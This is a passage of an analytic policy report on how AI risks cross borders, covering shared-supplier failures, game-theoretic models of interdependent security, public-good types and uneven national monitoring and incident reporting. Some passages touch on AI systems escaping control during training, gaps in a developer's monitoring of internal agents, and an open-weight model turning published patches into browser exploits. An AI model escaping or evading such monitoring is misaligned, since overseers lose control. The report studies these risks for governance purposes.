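These estimates could be wrong in either direction. As Raschka points out, developers may hold private models that reached the same level earlier. The true lag would then be longer, but only people who know about the private model could use the extra time. Open-weight models may also acquire a particular skill much sooner or later than their average score suggests. A 2024 Epoch AI report cited by Özcan and colleagues put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. So neither the general figure nor the one for hacking is a reliable guide to how soon a downloadable model could help someone make a pathogen.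 There would also be no lag if someone stole a closed model's weights.

### One fault in many countries

Suppose the hospitals in each of ten countries depend on a different AI system, and each system independently has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. The chance that two or more countries suffer a failure in the same year is 1.6%. If all ten countries instead use the same system, with the same 2% chance of failing, the chance that all ten suffer a failure together is 2%, slightly higher than the chance that even two did when their systems were separate.

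The average number of national failures is the same whether the ten countries use separate systems or share one: one every five years. With separate systems, a country whose system fails can nearly always get help from nine neighbours with working hospitals, but when a shared system fails, the neighbours' hospitals fail too. However, a large supplier may be much better at preventing failures than ten small ones, and if its risk were a tenth as high, the ten countries might reasonably prefer to share.

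Countries depend on a small number of suppliers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026) reports that the Australian financial regulator reviewed banks, insurers and retirement funds in late 2025 and found that they relied too heavily on outside AI vendors. These findings show dependence but do not show that anything failed.

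The best real example of this kind of failure is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, though no AI model was at fault. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in many countries within hours. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The failure spread because hospitals, airlines and banks had installed the same product, not because of an attacker or a weakness in any one country's rules.

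Buying from several AI companies gives limited protection against mistakes of judgement, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also shared many errors even when different companies had built them. Buying from several companies should still help if one of them has an outage.

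Far more has to go wrong for hospitals to fail in ten countries than for a model to give wrong answers on a test. Staff may notice a bad recommendation, and organisations use the same model for different purposes, with different checks. No one has yet observed a disaster in several countries that began with a fault in a shared AI model. The argument that one could happen rests on the concentration of suppliers, the shared errors in tests and past failures of ordinary software.

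How quickly a flaw spreads and gets fixed also depends on whether the model is hosted or downloaded. A company that hosts a model can introduce a flaw for all its customers within hours and fix it just as fast. A flaw in a downloaded model may cause harm more gradually because users run different versions, but each user must then learn of it and deal with it.

### Defences use the same routes

In October 2026, security researchers used AI to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. These shared flaws could harm many countries at once. Australian officials took several government sites down and urgently patched them. The discovery and the repair also crossed borders, so Australia benefited from work it had neither requested nor paid for.

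The same month brought a run of similar disclosures, which some people in the industry called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He still sees the strain on emergency cyber teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. He may be right, but those teams would also be strained if attackers were winning. The number of flaws defenders fix before anyone exploits them would be better evidence than how hard they are working.

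Open-weight models also help defenders. AISI says their benefits include private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and some kinds of safety research. A hospital or ministry that is not allowed to send its data abroad can run one on its own computers and use it to look for security weaknesses in them. For a country without a frontier developer, an open-weight model may be the only capable model that no foreign company or government can switch off.

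Defences do not always spread as fast as attacks. When programmers repair open-source software, they often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox, which has more than 200 million users, into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to develop.

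This experiment does not show that any attacker has done the same, but it means a patch can help attackers as well as users. One person with a downloaded model can use a published fix to start working out an attack straight away, whereas every user has to wait for the update and install it. Browsers usually update themselves within days, but servers in an understaffed ministry may wait for months, and attackers can use the published fix to break into them during that time.

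## When does one country's weak protection endanger the rest?

A ministry that leaves its servers unpatched for months may harm only its own citizens, or it may give attackers a way into other countries. Its neglect can also make protection less worthwhile for neighbouring countries. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) explains how this happens, using airline luggage as an example.

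An airline can screen the bags that its own passengers check in, but it also receives bags from connecting flights, which almost no airline screened in 1988. In December of that year, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Terrorists had checked the bomb in with a different airline in Malta. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) recounts that staff in Frankfurt and London let it through because they assumed that someone in Malta had inspected it.

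### Two neighbours and one danger

The same model applies if two countries, A and B, replace the airlines. Without protection, each has a chance *p* of a disaster that starts at home and causes a loss *L*. An unprotected neighbour adds a chance *q* that such a disaster arrives from abroad. Protection costs *c* and prevents every disaster that would have started at home, which also spares the neighbour, but it doesn't stop disasters that start in the other country. A second disaster adds no damage, because the first has already destroyed everything at risk.

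The table shows A's expected cost in each case, with *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 185.

| | B protects | B does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | c = 185 | c + qL = 285 |
| A does not protect | pL = 200 | pL + (1 − p)qL = 280 |

The factor (1 − *p*) appears because a disaster from abroad adds to A's loss only if A has not already had one of its own.

If B protects, A should too as long as *c* < *pL*. If B does not, A should protect only if *c* + *qL* < *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*, which simplifies to the stricter limit *c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. When *c* lies between *p*(1 − *q*)*L* and *pL*, each country does best by copying the other. "Both protect" and "neither protects" are then both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone.

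With these numbers, the two limits are 180 and 200, and the cost of protection, 185, falls between them. A country with a protected neighbour saves money by buying protection, since it pays 185 instead of 200. If the neighbour is unprotected, buying protection raises the country's total cost from 280 to 285. The two countries can therefore stay unprotected indefinitely at a cost of 280 each, although both would pay only 185 if they acted together.

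Over a hundred years, A could expect 20 disasters to start at home. Protection would prevent all of them, but if B is unprotected, a disaster would still arrive from abroad in two of those 20 years. A would therefore pay the full cost of protection to avoid 18 losses instead of 20.

The cost of protection also determines what kind of agreement the countries need. Below 180, they need none, because each protects itself whatever the other does. Between 180 and 200, a credible assurance is enough, since a government that believes its neighbour will act wants to act too. Between 200 and 280, both are better off if both protect themselves, but each would gain more by breaking its promise, so they need enforcement. Above 280, both are better off unprotected.

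B's weakness harms A much more by endangering it than by discouraging it from buying protection. It adds 100 to A's expected cost when A is protected, but lowers the value of A's protection by only 20. With more unprotected neighbours, though, protection can become worth almost nothing. Kunreuther and Heal contrast a bomb, which can destroy only one plane, with a computer virus, which can infect every machine on a network. If A has nine unprotected neighbours, each with an independent 0.1 chance of infecting it, protection is worth buying only if it costs less than about 77. With 49 such neighbours, the limit is close to 1. For bombs in luggage, the limit stays near 180 however many airlines there are, because each bag can go to only one of them. Malware and contagious diseases are closer to the virus case because they copy themselves.

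### How a few countries can bring in the rest

If enough countries protect themselves, the others may find it worthwhile to follow, which economists call tipping. Suppose ten countries have the same *p*, *q* and *L* as before, and protection costs 100. No country wants to go first. Once three have protected themselves, though, each of the other seven faces only six unprotected neighbours, which raises the value of its own protection to about 106, so all seven join. Each country's expected cost falls from about 690 to 100. If protection cost 185, however, nine of the ten would have to protect themselves before the last one followed, so a small group can tip the rest only if protection is fairly cheap.

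One country's weak protection can endanger the rest if that country is the source of most of the danger. In an example from Heal and Kunreuther, three airlines each stand to lose 1,000. Two are fairly safe, each with a 10% chance of loading a bomb onto one of its own planes and a 10% chance of passing one to each of the others. The third is careless and has a 30% chance of passing a bomb to each of the safer two. Screening would cost the safer airlines 85 each, but it is worth only 63 to each of them while nobody else screens. If the careless airline starts screening, the value rises to 90 and both of the others follow. Their expected costs fall from 433 to 85 each, so they could pay the careless airline's entire bill of 200 and still save money.

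Heal and Kunreuther also proved that, under certain conditions, the smallest group able to tip the rest is the cheapest to persuade. This group consists of the members that pass on the most harm, which may not be the least protected. A government looking for allies on AI should therefore start with the countries that could cause the most harm abroad, rather than with those that have poor monitoring but little capacity to cause such harm.

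The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the usual example of tipping between countries. *Earth stewardship*, a paper on environmental policy, credits its success partly to the threat of trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. As more countries joined, those outside stood to lose more trade. But the protocol was unusually easy to agree on. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the public understood the danger of skin cancer, scientists agreed on the cause, and industry had reasonable substitutes. For most countries the benefits exceeded the costs, and some influential ones had reason to act alone. Few of those conditions hold for catastrophic AI risk, where experts dispute the probability and the mechanism.

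### Where the model fails

The argument so far assumes that protection stops only harm that starts at home. Some defences also stop harm from abroad, which reverses the result. For example, the Israeli airline El Al checked transferred bags as well as its own, and a fully effective vaccine protects people wherever the infection came from.

Suppose that A's protection still costs 185 but now stops every disaster, imported or not. With protection, A's total cost is 185 whatever B does. Without it, A's expected cost is 200 if B is protected and 280 if B is not, so a weak neighbour gives A more reason to protect itself. Tipping also becomes impossible, because each country that protects itself makes protection less valuable to the rest. If protection cost 240, only one of the two countries would buy it.

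Many defences against AI-related harm also work against harm from abroad. A software patch closes a flaw to attackers at home and abroad, and Belmar's circuit breakers in the earlier example would have stopped a disturbance at the border. The original model fits measures that control what people do inside a country, such as testing models before release, supervising data centres and checking who works in biological laboratories. When its neighbours are careless, a government gets less from those measures and more from defences at its border or on its own machines. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) notes that several models of this type leave out defences against imported harm, and that most treat the parties as acting separately, although in practice they often protect themselves jointly.

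The assumption that a second disaster adds no damage also matters a great deal. The assumption fits an airline that a single bombing can bankrupt, as the Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. But two gas attacks that kill 60 people each are twice as bad as one. If losses simply add up, an unprotected A with an unprotected neighbour expects to lose 300 instead of 280, and protection saves it 200 whatever B does. At a price of 185, A should always buy it. Heal and Kunreuther confirm that tipping disappears in this case. So for disasters just large enough to count as catastrophes, a careless neighbour is still dangerous but is no reason for a country to neglect its own protection.

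Deliberate attackers can also choose their targets. A visible burglar alarm may send the burglar next door, and *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) models the same conflict between defenders who share a network. Stronger security in one place makes an infection less likely to spread to the others, but it also pushes attackers towards them. One country's strong protection can therefore endanger the rest when the threat comes from hackers or terrorists, but not when it comes from accidents.

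Finally, the model assumes that *p* and *q* are known. Nobody has reliable values for either in the case of AI, so two governments could agree on the mathematics and still disagree about whether protection is worth its cost.

### Weakest link, total effort or best shot

Economists call safety from a worldwide disaster a public good because one country can enjoy it without leaving less for others, and nobody can shut the others out. They once assumed that every public good was a total-effort problem, in which the amount available is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other possibilities. In a weakest-link problem, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, and in a best-shot problem, everyone gets as much as the largest contributor provides.

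Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, applied the same distinction to countries. The Resources article *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives an example of each type. One country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Slowing climate change depends on total emissions. Eradicating smallpox required every country to stop transmission, and the last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977.

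Suppose three countries have protection levels of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and one unit of money raises any country's level by 0.05.

| Type of problem | Protection now | After one unit in the weak country | After one unit in a strong country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| Total-effort | 2.1 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Best-shot | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

In a weakest-link problem, the next unit of spending should go to the weak country. In a best-shot problem, it should go to one of the strong countries, because it would take twelve units just to bring the weak country level with them. In a total-effort problem, it should go wherever it buys the most protection, which will often be the weak country because it has not yet taken the cheapest steps.

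A pure weakest-link problem usually requires an attacker who looks for the weakest place. Suppose instead that the same accident threatens all three countries independently, that each country's protection level is its chance of stopping the accident, and that one failure anywhere harms everyone. The chance that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 24%. Spending a unit in the weak country raises that chance to 28%, while spending it in a strong one raises it to just under 26%. The weak country is still the best place to spend, but improvements elsewhere also help.

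The three types fail in different ways. Hirshleifer found that people underprovide a weakest-link good less than an ordinary one, because nobody can rely on others to make up for their own neglect. They underprovide a best-shot good more. *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, observes that leaders would usually rather leave the bill to another country that can afford it. The asteroid is an extreme case because everyone would die if nobody acted, and there the Resources article confidently predicts that someone would pay. With a weakest-link problem, a country may also be willing to help but unable to. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and according to the Resources article, the world probably could not eradicate smallpox today.

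### Which type is each danger?

No one has measured how the dangers from AI fit these types, so we have to infer the answer from how each danger would start and spread. The answer also depends on whether the aim is to prevent a disaster or to limit the damage from one.

Preventing an attack with a contagious pathogen is largely a weakest-link problem. An attacker can look for the country with the laxest laboratories and suppliers, and a single release could spread everywhere, so excellent screening in one country does not make up for its absence in another. Developing a vaccine afterwards is a best-shot problem, since one good vaccine can serve the world if its makers share it. Chemical attacks and pathogens that do not spread between people fit none of the three types well, because most of the harm stays near the point of release.

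Cyberattacks are mainly a total-effort problem. A flaw in one country's hospital computers does not expose another country's hospitals, and each repaired system is one less target. But inside a shared company network, one unpatched machine can be enough to expose the rest, as happened with NotPetya. Finding a flaw in widely used software is closer to a best-shot problem, because researchers in one country can find it for everyone, as they did with PHP. Every user must still install the repair.

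Loss of control is a weakest-link problem, but only among the organisations able to train or run a sufficiently capable system. If one of them lets such a system escape, the caution of the others does not undo it. The research needed to keep systems under control is closer to a best-shot problem, because a method that one laboratory discovers could work for all, although it protects only the country that discovered it if it stays secret. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) notes that a government may not want to share some safety research with a rival, because that research also makes AI more capable or requires very capable AI to carry out.

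When AI fails in critical systems, limiting the harm depends mostly on countries' total effort. Countries that can share spare hospital beds and backup power can together absorb a loss smaller than their combined reserves. Where many countries use the same system, finding the fault in advance is more of a best-shot problem, because a single careful customer could discover it and warn the supplier.

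The World Internet Conference's "barrel effect", in which everyone is only as safe as the least protected country, describes engineered pandemics and escaped AI systems reasonably well. It is a poor description of most cyberattacks and of failures in hospitals or power grids, because in those cases a badly protected country mostly adds to the total harm, and its neighbours can do a lot to protect themselves.

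### Could one ungoverned place be enough?

The most extreme weakest-link argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, and some are grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, a set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless three features of the present world change enough:

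- states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing terrible acts;
- the world has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake;
- people's motives vary, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is far above the threshold of 50 deaths in California's law.

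Bostrom imagines a biological weapon so powerful that one malicious use could start a pandemic that kills billions. He argues that it would then be unacceptable for "even a single state" to lack the means to stop its citizens from using it. In his view, a state that refused to adopt them for privacy reasons would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it were otherwise well governed.

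The conclusion is hard to avoid if the weapon is as Bostrom describes, but that is a demanding condition. In his examples, the outcome depends heavily on how much damage a single attack does. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If they could make a pathogen able to kill billions in the same time, he expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years. No AI-assisted attack has come close to this, and experts dispute how much models help people make such weapons. Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

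The ungoverned place must also contain someone willing and able to act. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought biological and nuclear weapons, and he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. At one in a million, the world would have about 8,000 such people, but a country of 5 million would have only five, and perhaps none of them would have the skill. A small lawless country's own population would therefore add little danger. The greater danger is that capable people would move there, or that its residents would get the skill they lack from a downloaded model.

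Attackers would also need equipment and materials. Bostrom proposes that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. Even with advice from a copied model, an attacker in a country without controls would then have to order the DNA from a company in a country with controls. This protection would fail if suitable machines were on sale everywhere or if the attacker could use ordinary materials.

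Lastly, the argument assumes that other countries cannot defend themselves once an attack has begun. If a vaccine were already in use, one country's neglect would no longer endanger the others, but a vaccine that scientists have yet to invent would help much less. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which would be too slow against a deadlier disease that spread as fast.

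One ungoverned place could therefore be enough for a catastrophic pandemic, but only if attackers could work there without outside suppliers and defences arrived too late. The argument is much weaker for a cyberattack or a failed power grid. This difference matters because Bostrom's general remedy is a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones. He estimates that it would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output. He also warns that it could help despots stay in power, and he does not recommend it overall. Controlling a few suppliers would offer less protection but would restrict everyone's freedom far less.

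### Do only the frontier states matter?

A sceptic could reply that weak protection in most countries doesn't matter, because only a few states have frontier developers. Chatham House observes that developing countries largely lack frontier AI of their own and depend on technology from the United States or China. Blomquist and colleagues discuss a similar idea from the economist Mancur Olson, the "privileged group", whose members have enough resources and enough to gain that they will provide a public good whatever anyone else does. If the United States and China are such a group, they could make AI safer for everyone just by protecting themselves.

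This objection is strong for accidents during training. A system that escapes during training or testing escapes from computers its developer owns or rents. A country with neither such a developer nor the data centres it uses could triple its spending on monitoring without changing the chance of an escape. It would still have reason to prepare for the consequences, as Australia found after the Medicare breach.

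Even a small group of states can fail to protect themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that institutions that favour stronger safeguards may fear losing an advantage to faster rivals. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, a lost lead would be part of the cost of protection. If it raised that cost from 185 to 230, two rivals would still be better off if both protected themselves, but neither could rely on the other's promise to do so. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may intensify the race between them.

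Weak protection in one country can endanger others when copied models are misused. Anyone who can rent enough hardware can run an open-weight model without the developer seeing how it is used, and these models now catch up with closed models' hacking skills within months. Stopping an attacker then depends on the cloud company, the sellers of materials, and the target's own defenses, any of which may be in countries that will never train a frontier model.

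Defenders of the objection could answer that the frontier states can ban developers from publishing dangerous models. A ban would work for some future models if every country with a capable developer took part and nobody stole the weights. But it would also deprive poorer countries of models they could run and adapt themselves, and it wouldn't affect models people have already downloaded, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

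## How unevenly do countries monitor AI, and what does that cost others?

Governments can respond to a danger abroad only if someone notices it and tells them. Nobody has measured how quickly each country would detect a serious AI failure. The nearest substitutes are surveys of what governments have set up, which show large gaps even among rich countries.

### An assessment of 24 countries

The broadest survey is in the World Internet Conference's November 2026 report, which grades 24 countries on how ready they are to deal with risks from frontier AI. Its researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether the law requires anyone to report AI incidents. They then used fixed rules to turn the answers into grades on 22 indicators, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. They used only public evidence available by 31 August 2026, and counted exercises, enforcement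 and similar actions only if these had taken place since the start of 2024.

The Conference considers a country with a grade of S or A to have "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows how many countries reached that level on four indicators, and what an A requires.

| Indicator | Countries with stable arrangements | What an A requires |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting risk signals | About two-thirds (16) | An official body responsible for monitoring AI risks, an official risk report, and either regular reports or a recent warning |
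| Responding to incidents | About 40% (9 or 10) | An emergency plan that covers AI, a recent exercise or real response, and some arrangement for coordination, review or recovery |
| Cross-border notification and exercises | Fewer than 30% (at most 7) | A recent multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and either an information-sharing agreement or a joint warning |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter (6) | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of handling a recent incident |

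At least about ten of the 24 countries therefore have stable arrangements for spotting AI risks in general, but not for learning about particular incidents. Part of this difference comes from the grading rules. A government can earn an A for spotting risks by assigning the job to an office and publishing regular reports, whereas an A for incident reporting requires a law and evidence that someone has used it. Controls on deployment, such as the power to suspend a dangerous system, were the least common, with only about a fifth of the countries having stable ones.

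The sample contains 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries, and three from the World Bank's two lower groups: Egypt, Ethiopia and India. High-income countries did best overall and were particularly strong in safety research, testing and specialised institutions. The upper-middle-income countries had made progress on laws and on monitoring and response, but lagged in assigning responsibility for harm and in working with other countries. The three poorest countries did about as well overall as the upper-middle-income group, but were weaker in technical testing.

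Income explains only part of the pattern. China, which has several frontier developers, is in the same group as Mexico and Vietnam, so the group's average describes none of them well. The results for the poorest countries are also based on very little data. The Conference uses three indicators for monitoring and response, so the three countries in this group have only nine grades in total. Changing one grade would move the group's result by 11 percentage points, compared with less than 3 in the high-income group.

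### What the grades leave out

The assessment leaves out more than 160 countries. They probably monitor AI less well than the countries it covers, because the researchers chose countries partly based on how much public information was available, and a government that publishes nothing about AI incidents was less likely to be graded. The Conference warns against applying the findings to other countries.

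The grades also describe countries' formal arrangements more than how well they work. None of the questions behind the four indicators above covers whether a warning arrived in time or how many companies obey a duty to report. Australia is a high-income country with its own AI Safety Institute, but its officials learned of the Medicare breach only when OpenAI told them, almost three months later.

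Some grades may be too low. The researchers counted general cybersecurity and data-protection rules only if they explicitly covered AI, even though a ministry might well learn of an AI-assisted attack through rules that don't mention it. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), for example, describes India's cybersecurity and data-protection frameworks as robust but finds significant gaps in how they deal with AI. The researchers also recorded "no" whenever they found no evidence, so a country that keeps its emergency plans secret is recorded the same way as one that has none.

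The writing group has a stake in the results. Its members came from the Conference and three Chinese institutions, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax also contributed, and China was one of the countries assessed. The report recommends more international cooperation and names the Conference as a place where it could happen. In its favour, the report publishes every question and grading rule, so a sceptic could repeat the assessment, and it does not rank countries. The low grades for incident reporting are also fairly believable because other researchers with different interests have found much the same.

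### Who can test a frontier model?

A stricter measure of monitoring is whether a government's own staff can test a frontier model. The main group for such work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of the 11 countries below high income in the Conference's assessment belongs to it. Membership is an imperfect measure of testing ability, since China is not a member but has its own testing institutes, including the one that helped write the Conference's report.

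Members of the network don't all do the same work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces what each one did in three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Eight of the ten members ran a model at least once, but there is no published record of Kenya or Canada doing so.

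In the last exercise, which tested AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and labelled data in Kiswahili. A lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Kenya's work improved the test, but there is no evidence in the record that Kenya could repeat the test alone if its government became worried about a new model. Canada had a similar role, so national income can't fully explain how the roles were divided. Adan and colleagues note that it is unclear from the documents whether either country chose its role.

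This division of labour lowers the quality of the tests. Automated scoring of the agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part in the exercise, and Kenya had no control over the scoring tools. The people most likely to notice wrong scores in these languages therefore had little ability to correct the scoring software.

Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African projects that evaluated AI between 2022 and 2025. All relied on temporary grants, credits or partnerships, and none documented access to a company's model before its release. At best, such projects can detect a dangerous ability after the company has released the model to the public.

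Testing also protects people only if someone can act on the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of all provisions were legally binding, and almost none of the testing bodies had the power to act on what they found. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

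Laws that require companies to report AI incidents are rare too. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists them only in the EU and California as of May 2026, with New York to follow in 2027. The Conference's figure is about six countries. Much of the difference may come from how the Conference counts, because it credits EU law separately to France, Germany and Italy, and can credit a state's law to the whole United States.

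Even a very capable institute may lack access to the most important models. Britain's AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over a model, so it relies on their goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). AISI regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and was testing it by 10 September (The New Indian Express, 2026, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*), about three months after the model first appeared.

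Monitoring is also uneven within the leading countries. In October 2026, the American evaluation group METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents.

### What late detection costs

A blind spot in one country harms others most directly by delaying the moment when anyone starts to respond. The cost of the delay depends on how fast the problem grows. If a problem doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it has grown by a factor of

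2^(*t*/*d*)

Suppose a malicious program that copies itself has infected ten computers, and the number doubles every two days. It will have infected 320 computers after 10 days and 40,960 after 24 days. If one in every hundred infected computers is abroad, a country that detects the program on day 10 has let it spread to about three computers abroad, while a country that detects it on day 24 has let it spread to about 410.

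The extra two weeks matter much less if the problem grows slowly.

| Doubling time | Growth after 10 days | Growth after 24 days | Effect of the extra 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 32 times | 4,096 times | 128 times larger |
| 7 days | 2.7 times | 10.8 times | 4 times larger |
| 30 days | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times larger |

No real problem doubles forever, since malware runs out of vulnerable machines and a disease runs out of people to infect. Some problems don't grow at all. The delay in discovering the Medicare breach, for example, left the flaw open to others but did not multiply the original harm. By contrast, if WannaCry had started on one computer and grown at a steady rate to 200,000 in a day, it would have doubled about every 80 minutes, and a government that checked its warnings each morning would have been far too late.

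If a problem doubles every two days, an instrument that can detect it at a hundredth of the usual size finds it only about 13 days sooner, because a hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings. OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach 29 days before the company told Australia. For a problem growing that fast, telling Australia promptly would have gained more time than making the instruments a hundred times more sensitive.

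Neighbours with good monitoring can make up for some of the delay in a country with weak monitoring. In the example of the malicious program, the first foreign infection appears after about a week, when total infections reach 100. If the neighbour detects it and warns others, the world learns of the program on day 7, even if the country where it started would not have noticed until day 24. Weak monitoring is therefore most dangerous when nothing crosses the border until it is too late to prevent the harm. Other countries may see no sign that someone is making a pathogen in a laboratory until it is released, which is one reason why preventing such an attack is a weakest-link problem.

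### How missing reports distort the picture

Governments also use past incidents to judge which systems are dangerous and whether they are getting safer. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents combines how much people use AI, how often it causes harm, and how much of that harm people report.

Suppose two countries, Arden and Belmar, each have a million people who use AI systems at work. In one year, Arden has 100 serious incidents and reports 50% of them, while Belmar has 400 and reports 5%.

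| | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 400 |
| Share reported | 50% | 5% |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 20 |

Belmar's systems cause four times as much harm as the other country's, but their recorded incidents make them look less than half as dangerous. A third country choosing between the two countries' suppliers would probably pick Belmar's, the more harmful ones. If Belmar then started to report half of its incidents, its recorded total would rise from 20 to 200 even though its systems were no less safe. That gives its government a reason not to monitor them closely, as governments have sometimes had with other dangers.

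The best-known public databases of AI incidents collect them mainly from the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that these databases miss whatever goes unreported and contain too many cases involving large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) used three such databases to study harm to children, and for the same reason advises against treating its figures as global. Near misses are probably even less likely to be recorded, because events that hurt nobody rarely make the news.

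One of these databases, the AI Incident Database, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. The 55% rise could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it or that journalists paid more attention, and the count alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

A single report can also greatly change the count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the same database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm by American users, or failed to discourage it. They found two cases in 2024 and between about 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure is much larger mainly because some entries that year covered many conversations at once, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. If a company in another country made no such statement, its users could suffer just as much harm without appearing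 in the data.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing trends instead of totals, because a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. If Belmar always reports 5% of its incidents, a doubling in its records reflects a doubling in harm. The method fails when a country reports nothing or when its reporting changes, for example after a new law takes effect. In such cases they recommend giving no estimate, which is better than treating a lack of reports as evidence of safety.

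### Does risky work move to where monitoring is weak?

A country with weak monitoring might also attract people who want to avoid being watched. If so, strict rules in one country would partly move the danger elsewhere instead of reducing it. This is plausible, but there is little evidence that AI developers or attackers move for this reason.

Frontier developers would find it hard to move to a country with weaker monitoring because they need enormous data centres. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on the UN's new scientific panel on AI. A small state could offer freedom from inspection, but it could not quickly supply the chips and electricity needed to train a frontier model. Some work may still have moved, because some risky tasks, such as running a finished model without safeguards, need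 much less hardware than training does.

Developers may also have little reason to relocate, because they can already disclose less in some countries than in others. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere while giving European customers full documentation and customers elsewhere only the minimum their countries require. Keeping two sets of documents costs little compared with building a second model. On this view, a country with weak monitoring gets less information about the models it uses, even if no laboratory ever opens there.

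Schwab and colleagues also cite the counterargument that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself. A company that has signed the code would have to pay extra to make a less safe version for other markets, so customers elsewhere get the safer one too. Both arguments could be right, in which case people in a weakly monitored country would also benefit from European safeguards but be less able to check that they work.

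Attackers have sometimes sought out permissive places. Al-Qaeda, for example, ran training camps in Afghanistan before 2001. The Taliban government knew the group was there and sheltered it, so better monitoring by that government would not have closed the camps. The example is evidence that attackers value a state's protection, not that they look for states unable to detect them.

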